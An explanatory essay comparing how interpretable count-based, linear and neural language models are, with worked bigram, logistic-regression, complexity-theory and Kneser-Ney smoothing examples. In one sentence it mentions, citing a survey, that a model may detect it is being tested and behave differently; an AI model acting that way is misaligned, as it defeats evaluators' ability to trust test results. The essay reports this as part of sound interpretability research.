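# Is deep learning more interpretable than earlier statistical language models, and in what sense?

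## Count-based, linear and neural text models, and what it means to interpret one

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and almost nothing to "of" or "wasn't". A program can write text by picking a word according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating the calculation. Chatbots compose their answers this way.

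Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Earlier text models stored counts of word sequences, or one weight per word, so each number was labeled with the word or sequence it belonged to. Today's neural models store billions of numbers without such labels. Understanding a model can mean understanding its stored numbers, what it computes on the way to an answer, the procedure that trained it, or what it will do on the next input. The older models seem easier to understand, but the ranking may differ across these four senses.

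### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. By about 1950, Claude Shannon and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge had formalised the idea of predicting upcoming words. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM developed n-gram language models between 1975 and 1985, and coined the term "language model".

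The bigram model, with n = 2, uses only the single preceding word. Its estimate is a fraction: how often the pair occurred in the training text, divided by how often the first word occurred. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, work this out on 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a defunct dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in those sentences and "want" follows it 827 times, so

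P(want | i) = 827 / 2,533 = 0.33.

To get the probability of the whole sentence "I want English food", the model multiplies five such fractions. The probability is 0.25 that a sentence begins with "i", 0.33 that "want" follows "i", 0.0011 that "english" follows "want", 0.5 that "food" follows "english", and 0.68 that a sentence ends after "food". The product is 0.000031.

The same table gives "I want Chinese food" a probability of about 0.00019, about six times higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from one entry, since "chinese" follows "want" in six of its 927 occurrences and "english" follows it only about once. Jurafsky and Martin remark that such a number reflects the diners of Berkeley more than English grammar.

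The bigram model has two limits. It predicts "food" from "english" alone, ignoring "I want". Most cells of the table are also zero, so the model would give zero probability to a good sentence with one new word pair. Practical models use smoothing, which moves some probability from word sequences that occurred in training to ones that did not. Longer n-grams take in more context but leave more zeros in the table, which is why their builders wanted so much text. Google's collection of 5-grams came from a trillion words of English web pages.

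### Adding up word weights

A linear text model, by contrast, usually classifies texts, for example as spam or not spam, or as favourable or unfavourable reviews. Statistical methods spread from speech research to written text in the late 1980s. Training a classifier on labelled examples remained the dominant way to solve language problems until about 2019, when researchers began to prompt large language models instead.

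Logistic regression is the usual form. Suppose a restaurant service wants to know whether a message is a request for somewhere to eat, and suppose training has produced these weights (the numbers are invented): 0.1 for "i", 1.0 for "want", 0.5 for "english", 2.0 for "food", and a constant of −1.5 that goes into every sum. For "I want English food" the sum is

0.1 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 2.1.

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), maps any sum z to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.89, so the classifier outputs yes. "Food English want I" would get the same score, because word order has no effect unless the designer adds phrases to the list with their own weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labelled examples as closely as possible.

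The same arithmetic can predict the next word. A log-linear language model scores every candidate word by adding up the weights of the context features that apply to it, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. A feature with weight 0.7 roughly doubles a candidate's probability relative to the others, because e^0.7 is about 2.

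### Updating vectors in a transformer

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the neural language model in 2003. The transformer, introduced in 2017 for machine translation, is now the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Before a transformer can predict the word after "I want English", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split more. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. Nobody decides what the individual numbers mean, but tokens with similar uses end up with similar lists. For example, "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried".

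From here on there is one vector, or list of numbers, at each position in the text, and a stack of layers changes it step by step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe these running vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which each part of the network adds its result. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the vectors h:

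h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, the layer of neurons.

Attention moves information between positions. At every position, it multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query at "English" with the keys at "I", "want" and "English" gives three scores, say 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The attention unit mixes the three value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector at "English". That vector now contains information from "want", which the bigram model no longer uses at this point. A real layer runs many such units, called heads, in parallel.

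The neuron layer works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and, in the original transformer, replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies a second set of weights, the neuron's direction, by the activation and adds the result to the vector. The weighted sum is the same calculation the restaurant classifier uses, and Jurafsky and Martin introduce logistic regression as a component of every neural network layer. But the neuron's weights apply to numbered entries of a vector, such as entry 3,000, rather than to words such as "want" and "food".

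After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a last softmax converts the results into probabilities. A well-trained model gives "food" a substantial probability. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and after each error the training algorithm slightly adjusts all the model's numbers, called weights, to make the right token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The largest models now have many trillions of weights. Assistants are then trained further on instructions with good answers, on human preferences between answers, and on problems with checkable solutions.

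### Parameters, activations and behaviour

A parameter is a number set during training and stored in the model. The count of 827, the weight of 2.0 for "food" and every entry in a transformer's matrices are parameters. An activation is a number that a neural network computes while processing a particular text. For example, the embedding of "bank" consists of parameters and is the same in every sentence, while the vector at its position some layers later consists of activations and can differ depending on whether the rest of the sentence is about a river or a loan. A model's behaviour is the probabilities it outputs, or the text a program samples from them.

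Interpretability can likewise apply to a model's parameters, representations or behaviour. The parameters are interpretable if someone can say what each stored number stands for and how it contributes to a prediction. The representations are interpretable if someone can say what information the activations carry about the text. The behaviour is interpretable if someone can describe in human terms what the model will do over a range of inputs, and can check that description.

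For a bigram model, interpreting the parameters, the activations and the behaviour are hardly separate tasks. The model computes its output from stored counts with one division, so it has no learned representations to study. Its behaviour can also be tested completely. The restaurant model has a vocabulary of 1,446 words, and someone who tried each one as the preceding word would recover the model's table of probabilities. A linear classifier's intermediate results are the weights of the words present in the text, which are also its parameters. Only a neural network has activations that can be studied separately from its parameters. By 1991, Jeffrey Elman was studying them by tracking the hidden state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. A transformer also accepts contexts of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so any list of test inputs covers a tiny fraction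 of what it might receive.

Researchers now distinguish behavioural from mechanistic understanding because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. As Barez and colleagues define it, behavioural interpretability studies a model through pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set and treats everything between them as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines how the model's internal computations, meaning its activations (representations) and the parameters that produce them, relate to its behaviour.

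The survey counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it both examines a network's internals and supports a causal claim by intervening on them. The second condition excludes much of the work on network internals. For example, a probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that this information can be extracted from the activations, but does not show whether the model uses it. The finding becomes mechanistic if a researcher then alters the activations along the direction the probe found and the model's choice of verb changes to match.

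Barez and colleagues list four problems with relying on behavioural evidence alone. First, test questions leak into the training data, and a benchmark can't distinguish between models once they all score near the top. Second, two models can give identical answers on a test set while one relies on a sound general rule and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Third, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Fourth, outputs alone don't show an engineer which part of a network to change to remove one ability without affecting the rest. Barez and colleagues add that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't establish that it lacks one. They also acknowledge that mechanistic accounts take a great deal of labour, are often incomplete, and don't automatically give anyone control over the behaviour they explain.

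### Lipton's four notions of interpretability

Distinguishing behaviour from mechanism does not settle what counts as understanding a mechanism. Lipton (2016) took up that question in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* after he found that researchers regularly called one model more interpretable than another without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, which concern how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations. He had classifiers and similar predictors in mind, but the terms also apply fairly well to language models.

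**Simulatability** is the strictest. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and all the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The calculation for "I want English food" qualifies because it only involves looking up five numbers and multiplying them. Lipton used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to show an ambiguity in this definition. The whole tree can be huge even when the path for any one case is short. Similarly, the restaurant table has about two million cells, but the sentence needs only five. Whether the model is simulatable depends on whether one means the single prediction or the entire table, and what counts as "reasonable" is a matter of judgement in either case.

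**Decomposability** means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a medical decision tree in which one branching point corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model that adds up five columns of anonymised data does very simple arithmetic, but it is not decomposable because nobody can say what the columns represent.

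The third notion, **algorithmic transparency**, is whether people understand the training procedure well enough to say what it will produce. Lipton notes that for a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. The resulting weights may still not make sense to anyone.

**Post-hoc explanation** accounts for a model's output without tracing how the model produced it. A program that classifies a tumour as malignant might display the most similar tumours from its records, and a doctor may find that useful without learning how the program reached its classification. People explain their own decisions in roughly this way, without access to what their neurons did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed, and an explanation can be convincing without being faithful.

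Lipton doubted that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks on all of these counts. In 2016 he classed visualizations of a network's learned representations as post-hoc explanations, along with verbal justifications. By the criteria of Barez and colleagues, this kind of study of activations counts as mechanistic once an intervention supports it. So two people can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether neural networks have become more transparent or only easier to explain after the fact.

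### Two views of the older models

The move to neural networks is usually described as a trade-off. In *Natural Language Processing*, a lecture course at the University of Padua, Satta teaches that neural language models predict words more accurately, generalise better across similar contexts and can use more distant ones, but they are more complex and slower, take longer to train "and are less interpretable". Satta adds that an n-gram model is still the right tool for many smaller tasks.

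Belinkov and Glass (2018) explained the reasoning behind this view in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. Many older systems took as inputs properties that linguists had already named, such as word classes, syntactic categories and semantic relations, so one could in principle look up how much importance the trained model assigned to each. A network that takes in word vectors and outputs a label has no such named properties in between, and much of the research they surveyed tested whether the network had developed equivalents. They hedged the point in a footnote, asking how feasible it really was to interpret older systems and mentioning support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on selected training examples, often in a space with very many dimensions.

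In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, John Wentworth illustrates his argument with a small causal diagram of the sort found in Judea Pearl's work. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram looks transparent mostly because of its labels, which the mathematics never uses. If random strings replaced "sprinkler" and "rain", the model would make exactly the same predictions, but a reader would no longer know what it was about. The same structure could also describe how someone's sleep depends on exercise and the temperature of the bedroom.

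Wentworth defines interpretability as connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. On that definition, working out whether a node labeled "tree" corresponds to trees is the same problem as working out what a neuron responds to, and nobody has solved it for either. He considers it slightly lucky that deep learning won, because a network without labels doesn't give people the false impression that they understand it. However, he was criticizing logical, probabilistic and causal models, and his view needs some extension before it applies to a table of word counts, where the label on each row is the word that the model counts.

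## Arguments from definitions and from complexity theory

Some comparisons between linear and neural models can be made without an experiment once interpretability is defined. Lipton compared them on each of his notions of interpretability and judged linear models clearly better on only one, algorithmic transparency.

Lipton thought simulatability depended more on a model's size than on its type. Nobody can work through a linear model that has enough weights, and a long list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models may be less decomposable than deep networks because of their inputs. A deep network usually takes raw or lightly processed data, while a linear model often needs hand-built inputs to predict as well, and these can become so elaborate that nobody can say in plain words what they stand for. Lipton had seen this with hospital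 records, where linear models approached the accuracy of a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time, only by giving up decomposability. He also thought networks were better suited to some post-hoc explanations, because they learn representations that researchers can visualise, put into words or sort into clusters.

### Lipton's comparison applied to text

Lipton's point about algorithmic transparency applies to text with little change. Anyone who has the training text can work out exactly what a bigram table will contain. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights is nearly as predictable, because it too has a single solution. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood why their training procedures worked so well or could promise in advance that they would work on a new problem.

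A realistic n-gram model isn't simulatable as a whole. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a bigram table has 2.5 billion cells, and a table of five-word sequences has about 3 × 10²³, nearly all of them zero. Nobody can take in such a table, so Lipton's objection about size applies to n-gram models too. But a single prediction takes only a few look-ups. With a transformer, a person couldn't work through even one prediction. Llama 3.1 405B uses almost all of its parameters for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need nearly 13,000 years to process one token.

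The argument about decomposability is much weaker for text. A linear text model can use words as its inputs, and readers already understand words. Even the hand-built inputs of older language systems mostly had names. Lipton credits neural networks only for their inputs, but his definition also requires an intuitive explanation of every parameter and calculation. A transformer's tokens are readable, but the individual entries in its vectors usually aren't. Linear text models are therefore more decomposable, although a weight can change, or even switch sign, depending on which other inputs the model includes.

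Neural language models keep their advantage in post-hoc explanation. A table of counts has no learned representation to visualise, and it can't explain its output in words. Lipton was wary of verbal explanations, though. If developers train a model to reproduce people's explanations, the results may be plausible without being faithful.

A year later, Lipton (2017) pointed out in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that linear models are interpretable in the sense of being simple, but don't explain what in the world their predictions depend on. In an example from his earlier paper, a model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A readable model would show this association, but a reader would still need to know about the treatment to understand it. Similarly, the restaurant table shows that "chinese" followed "want"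 more often than "english" did, but not why. Lipton thought some complaints about neural networks apply to all models that learn from labelled examples, since linear models can't tell an essential correlation from a spurious one either.

### What the labels contribute

Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that a causal diagram looks transparent because of the names on its nodes, which the mathematics never uses. Word models are different because their labels are hard to remove permanently. If someone replaced "want" with a random string in the restaurant table, the program would still have to find that row whenever "want" appeared in the text, so feeding in one word at a time would recover all the labels. A row has to correspond to just a string of letters in the input, whereas a node called "rain" connects to the weather only through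 somebody's measurements, which may be wrong.

The argument does apply to the step from a word to its meaning. A table has a single row for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or loans. A weight of 2.0 for "food" reflects how messages containing that string differed from other messages in the training data, and that difference may not be an interest in eating.

It also applies to older statistical models with hidden variables. A topic model, for example, finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and identifies each group only by a number. People then name the groups by looking at their most probable words. Lipton counts this as a post-hoc explanation, so these models have the same problem as neural networks. A transformer has labels only at its input and output, where each stored vector belongs to a token. Even there, the label applies to the whole vector and doesn't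 give the meaning of its individual entries.

One reviewer of the post agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far, because the number of unlabelled parameters matters. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 parameters and a network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody understands either model, and calling one more interpretable is technically true but misleading. The reviewer suggested the title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too". According to a further comment, the gap might not be so large in practice, because a learned probabilistic model would need roughly as many parameters as a network unless people understood the process well enough to constrain the model heavily, as in a physics experiment, or the data were so noisy that a simple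 model captured all there was to learn.

Parameter count is a rough measure of interpretability. A large n-gram table can have more entries than a small neural network has weights, but a reader can look up one entry and understand it without the others. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa (2026) used size only to compare models of the same kind, counting non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in decision trees. Billa's reason was that there is no direct way to compare interpretability across kinds.

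Another commenter, a researcher in program synthesis (building software that writes programs), offered two readable alternatives to neural networks. One was decision trees that approximate more complicated models. The other was Deep3, a system based on learned programs, which the researcher said had matched the best character-level language models of its day. Someone replied that a decision tree approximating GPT-3 probably wouldn't be very interpretable, because one could trace any single decision back through the tree but couldn't predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher thought that being able to trace a decision was already an improvement on neural networks, and that the same criticism applied to any large piece of software.

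Wentworth extended his argument to software. He said that variables in large programs written by people often stop representing what their names suggest, which causes many bugs. He conceded that the problem is much more severe in automatically generated systems of the same size. This is a substantial concession, since most text models of either kind learn their parameters from data.

Part of the dispute is about what "interpretable" means. One commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that checks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in autumn, so the commenter called it interpretable. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, because the quantity inside it doesn't reliably track trees. The restaurant classifier meets the commenter's standard, since adding "food" to a message raises the score by 2.0 whatever else the message contains. It meets Wentworth's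 only if the score tracks whether people are looking for somewhere to eat, which no one can establish by reading the weights.

### Readable models and accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. What counts as interpretable depends on the field. For tables of named variables, she often favours models with only a few terms, because people can keep about seven things in mind at once.

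Rudin calls it a myth that such models necessarily predict less well, which is the usual objection to them. She says logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as deep networks when the data consist of meaningful, named features and have been prepared properly. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions.

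Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin and her colleagues got similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, with three rules about age, sex and previous offences. This is weaker evidence about deep learning than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owners published it.

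Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist in many fields. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. She offers this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't provide a way to find the readable model.

These arguments may not extend far to language models. Rudin restricts her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, and says the choice of algorithm matters for images and sound, which come as raw pixels and recordings. Text is somewhere in between. Individual words are meaningful, and a task such as filtering spam might depend on fairly few of them. Predicting the next word can depend on syntax, word order and something mentioned several pages earlier, and nobody has a list of readable features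 that covers all of this. If neural models predict much better than n-gram models, then n-gram models aren't in the set of nearly best models, and the Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect another readable model in that set, though it doesn't rule one out.

Rudin accepts some neural networks, and with colleagues she developed ones that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures and adding up the weighted similarities. These were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards, although the network still learns its own measure of similarity.

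She objects to explaining black boxes because explanations can't be completely faithful. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even when their predictions match, the two models may use different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so an explanation that uses race could match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

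This is a good argument against relying on imitations, but some explanations make a narrower claim about the original model. For example, the claim that deleting "food" from a message would reverse the classifier's answer can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model. The difficulty is finding and checking such claims.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used that difficulty to compare kinds of models. They treat a model as a function that takes a list of zeros and ones and returns yes or no. For a text classifier, each position in the list could say whether a particular word is present. They then define several questions about a prediction:

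- **Minimum change required:** can one reverse the answer by changing at most k inputs?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** are there k or fewer inputs whose current values guarantee the answer, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting completions:** if some inputs are fixed and the others are free, how many of the possible combinations get a yes?

We can answer all three by hand for the restaurant classifier because it is small. Suppose its list contains one more word, "recipe", with a weight of −1.2, because people who mention recipes usually want to cook. The other weights and the constant of −1.5 are unchanged, so "I want English food" still scores 2.1. The answer is yes for any score of zero or more.

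We can find the smallest change that reverses the answer by ranking the inputs by how much the score would fall if each one changed. Deleting "food" lowers the score by 2.0, adding "recipe" lowers it by 1.2, and deleting "want", "english" or "i" lowers it by 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1. The largest single change leaves a score of 0.1, which is still a yes. The two largest together bring it to −1.1, so the smallest change that reverses the answer has size two. One sentence this produces is "I want English recipe".

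The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. Fixing only the presence of "food" isn't enough, because in the worst case the message also contains "recipe" and none of the other words, and the score is 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.7. Fixing the presence of "food" and the absence of "recipe" guarantees a score of at least 0.5. So the classifier outputs yes because the message contains "food" and doesn't contain "recipe", regardless of the other words.

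The count keeps "food" present and lets the other four words vary, which gives 16 combinations. The answer is yes for all eight without "recipe". With "recipe", the score starts at −0.7, and only the four combinations that include "want" reach zero. The answer is therefore yes for 12 of the 16 combinations, or 75%.

Ranking the inputs takes very little time even for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but counting by checking every combination would mean going through 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Computer scientists describe such differences with complexity classes. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if a program can check evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time. For example, a list of words to change is evidence that a small change exists. The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete,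 and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP.

The results also involve three other classes. coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers have evidence that is easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would be in NP if one could get instant answers to NP questions. #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. In each row below, "complete" means among the hardest problems in the class. Barceló and colleagues also include the problem of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

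| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model strictly more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first kind. By this definition, linear models are more interpretable than multilayer networks on every question except counting. Counting is still easier for linear models in two ways. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can take the words one at a time and keep track of how many combinations produce each total. For any weights, it can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither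 method is available for multilayer networks. Decision trees are easier than linear models for counting but harder for finding the smallest sufficient reason, so neither ranks above the other overall.

In a neural network, an input may have no fixed importance. Suppose a tiny network detects complaints from the words "not" and "bad", each with a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent. One neuron computes not + bad. The other computes not + bad − 1, with any negative result replaced by zero. The score is the first neuron minus twice the second, minus 0.5. A message with only one of the words scores 0.5 and counts as a complaint, while "not bad" scores −0.5 and doesn't. Deleting either word from "not bad" changes the answer, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. With thousands of words and neurons, a program may have to search through combinations to find which words matter, because neurons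 of this type can reproduce any logical formula.

All of these results concern the worst case, and the separations depend on unproven assumptions. For the smallest change, the assumption is that P and NP are different, which remains an open question. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

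2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where n is the number of variables. For a million variables, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent is about 97% of n. This is still far from polynomial time, so the results in the table stand. But it is no longer safe to assume that every NP-complete problem of this type needs fully exponential time.

Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones. The classes in the table can't distinguish the two, since the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. The researchers therefore used parameterized complexity, which asks whether a problem becomes manageable when one quantity, such as the number of changed inputs, is small. For networks whose weights don't have too many digits, they showed that the smallest change is strictly harder to find with 36 layers than with 6, assuming that a certain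 hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. Before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, it supported a related assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* shows that researchers can still derive many limits on algorithms from that assumption alone, so the refutation didn't invalidate this part of the theory.

Worst-case hardness says fairly little about any particular trained network. Rudin's preferred models illustrate this from the other side. To find a good list of rules, she minimises

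(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. This optimisation is also computationally hard in general, yet her group's program solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute. A readable model may therefore be hard to find, even if questions about it are easy to answer once it is found. Answering questions about a network may also be manageable in practice despite being hard in theory. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a better theory would identify what makes particular models difficult.

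Barceló and colleagues' theorems also don't cover language models directly, but n-gram models are easy to analyse in the same way. A bigram model's prediction depends only on the preceding word, so that word is always a sufficient reason, and the prediction can't change unless that word is replaced. A transformer contains layers of the kind Barceló and colleagues studied, so one would expect questions about it to be at least as hard in general. But it also has attention, and it outputs a probability for every token instead of a yes or no.

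These questions are about single predictions as well. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall decision logic, for decision trees, linear models and neural networks. In both cases, a model counts as interpretable if a computer can find the explanation efficiently, which doesn't guarantee that a person will understand it. The smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier's answer might consist of 4,000 words, each contributing a little. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people.

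The complexity results answer part of Wentworth's argument. If someone replaced every word in a linear classifier's list with a random string, the smallest change would be just as easy to compute, so the classifier's advantage over networks in the table can't come from the labels. Correctly labeling every neuron in a network also wouldn't move any of the questions about it into an easier complexity class.

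## Reading the parameters of count-based and linear models

A reader can interpret the numbers in an n-gram or linear model because they are labeled. How much the reader can learn from them depends on how training changed them, and even a table of counts needs some adjustment before it predicts well.

### Smoothing the counts

The simplest way to remove the zeros from the Berkeley restaurant table is to add one to every count. When Jurafsky and Martin do this, the probability of "to" after "want" falls from 0.66 to 0.26. The word "want" occurs 927 times, and the method adds 1,446 made-up occurrences, one before each word of the vocabulary. A reader can still trace the new probability to its counts, (608 + 1) / (927 + 1,446), but it no longer reflects how often people said "to" after "want" when they asked about restaurants.

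Better methods subtract less from the observed counts. *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), describes how Kenneth Church and William Gale measured the right amount in 1991. They counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire, then counted the same pairs in another 22 million. Pairs that had occurred four times in the first half occurred 3.23 times on average in the second, and pairs that had occurred nine times occurred 8.26 times. For every count from two to nine, the loss was close to 0.75. Absolute discounting therefore subtracts a fixed discount D from each nonzero count and redistributes the freed probability according to a simpler model that ignores the preceding word.

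*An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) explains why plain word frequency works badly for the simpler model. Suppose "Francisco" is common in the training text but only ever follows "San". A model that falls back on frequency will assign "Francisco" too high a probability after words that never preceded it. Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney fixed this in 1995 by counting how many different words precede "Francisco" instead of how often it occurs.

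Chen and Goodman derive the rule as follows. Let c(vw) be the number of times w follows v, c(v) the number of times v occurs, and F(v) the number of different words that follow v. Let Q(w) be the simpler model, which is still unknown. The smoothed probability is

P(w | v) = max(c(vw) − D, 0) / c(v) + [D × F(v) / c(v)] × Q(w).

The square bracket is the freed probability, since discounting takes D from each of the F(v) different pairs that begin with v. Chen and Goodman then require the smoothed model to reproduce, on average, how often each word occurs in the training text:

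c(w) = Σ c(v) × P(w | v), summing over all preceding words v.

When they substitute the first formula into the second, c(v) cancels. With B(w) for the number of different words that precede w, and T for the number of different pairs in the text, this leaves

c(w) = c(w) − D × B(w) + D × T × Q(w),

and therefore

Q(w) = B(w) / T.

Discounting subtracts D from a word's count once for each different word that precedes it, so the simpler model has to add back the same total. For "Francisco", discounting subtracts D only once, however common the word is, so the simpler model adds back very little. Jurafsky and Martin call Q(w) the continuation probability.

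As an example, suppose that "strong" occurs ten times in the training text, always before one of four different words, and that three of the ten are "strong tea". With a discount of 0.75 and a continuation probability of 0.01 for "tea",

P(tea | strong) = (3 − 0.75) / 10 + (0.75 × 4 / 10) × 0.01 = 0.225 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.228.

Every term comes from counts a person could make in the text. A word that never followed "strong" but has the same continuation probability as "tea" gets 0.003. We can also calculate in advance how more training data would change the result. If the text contained one more "strong tea", the numerator would be 3.25, the denominator 11, and the probability 0.298. Doing the same for a neural network generally requires retraining it or using an approximation.

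The discount itself has no word attached. In the original method, D comes from a formula that uses only the number of n-grams that occur exactly once (n₁) and exactly twice (n₂):

D = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂).

Chen and Goodman's modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, which beat every other method they tested, uses separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more at each n-gram length. A search program finds the discounts with which the model best predicts a separate piece of text. A trigram model therefore has nine discounts, but each is still easy to interpret as the amount by which counts of that size tend to be too high.

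In a trigram model, the pair level is only a fallback, so it stores the number of different words that precede each pair instead of the pair's frequency. A reader could mistake these entries for ordinary counts, even though every label is correct.

### What a table of counts leaves out

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triples, and any real text contains only a tiny share of either. Jurafsky and Martin report that Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, counting punctuation marks, and have a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million pairs. Even if no pair occurred twice, the complete works would contain only about 0.1% of them.

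With longer sequences, the table nearly copies the text. A four-word model of Shakespeare has only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", and one sentence it generated, "It cannot be but so", is word for word from *King John*. Much like a concordance, an index of where each word occurs, such a table is accurate and complete but mostly describes the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin also generated sentences from models of the *Wall Street Journal* and found almost no phrases in common with the Shakespeare ones.

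Better prediction requires these longer sequences. Perplexity measures a language model's uncertainty on new text, roughly as the number of equally likely words it is choosing among. In a test on the *Wall Street Journal*, the most readable table, which held only word frequencies, had a perplexity of 962, compared with 170 for a table of word pairs and 109 for triples. Engineers who build large tables also make them harder to inspect by dropping rare sequences, rounding the probabilities to between four and eight bits, and keeping only a numerical code for each word in memory, with the words themselves on disk.

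The entries also don't contain general facts about grammar or meaning. In the restaurant data, "to" occurs 2,417 times and is followed by "eat" 686 times and "spend" 211 times. Jurafsky and Martin note that "to" usually precedes a verb, but they could see this only because they already knew which words were verbs. The table has no row for verbs, so if "to reserve" never occurred in the training text, the fact that "reserve" is a verb wouldn't help the model predict it. Kneser-Ney smoothing would give "reserve" a little probability, based on how many different words precede it anywhere in the training text.

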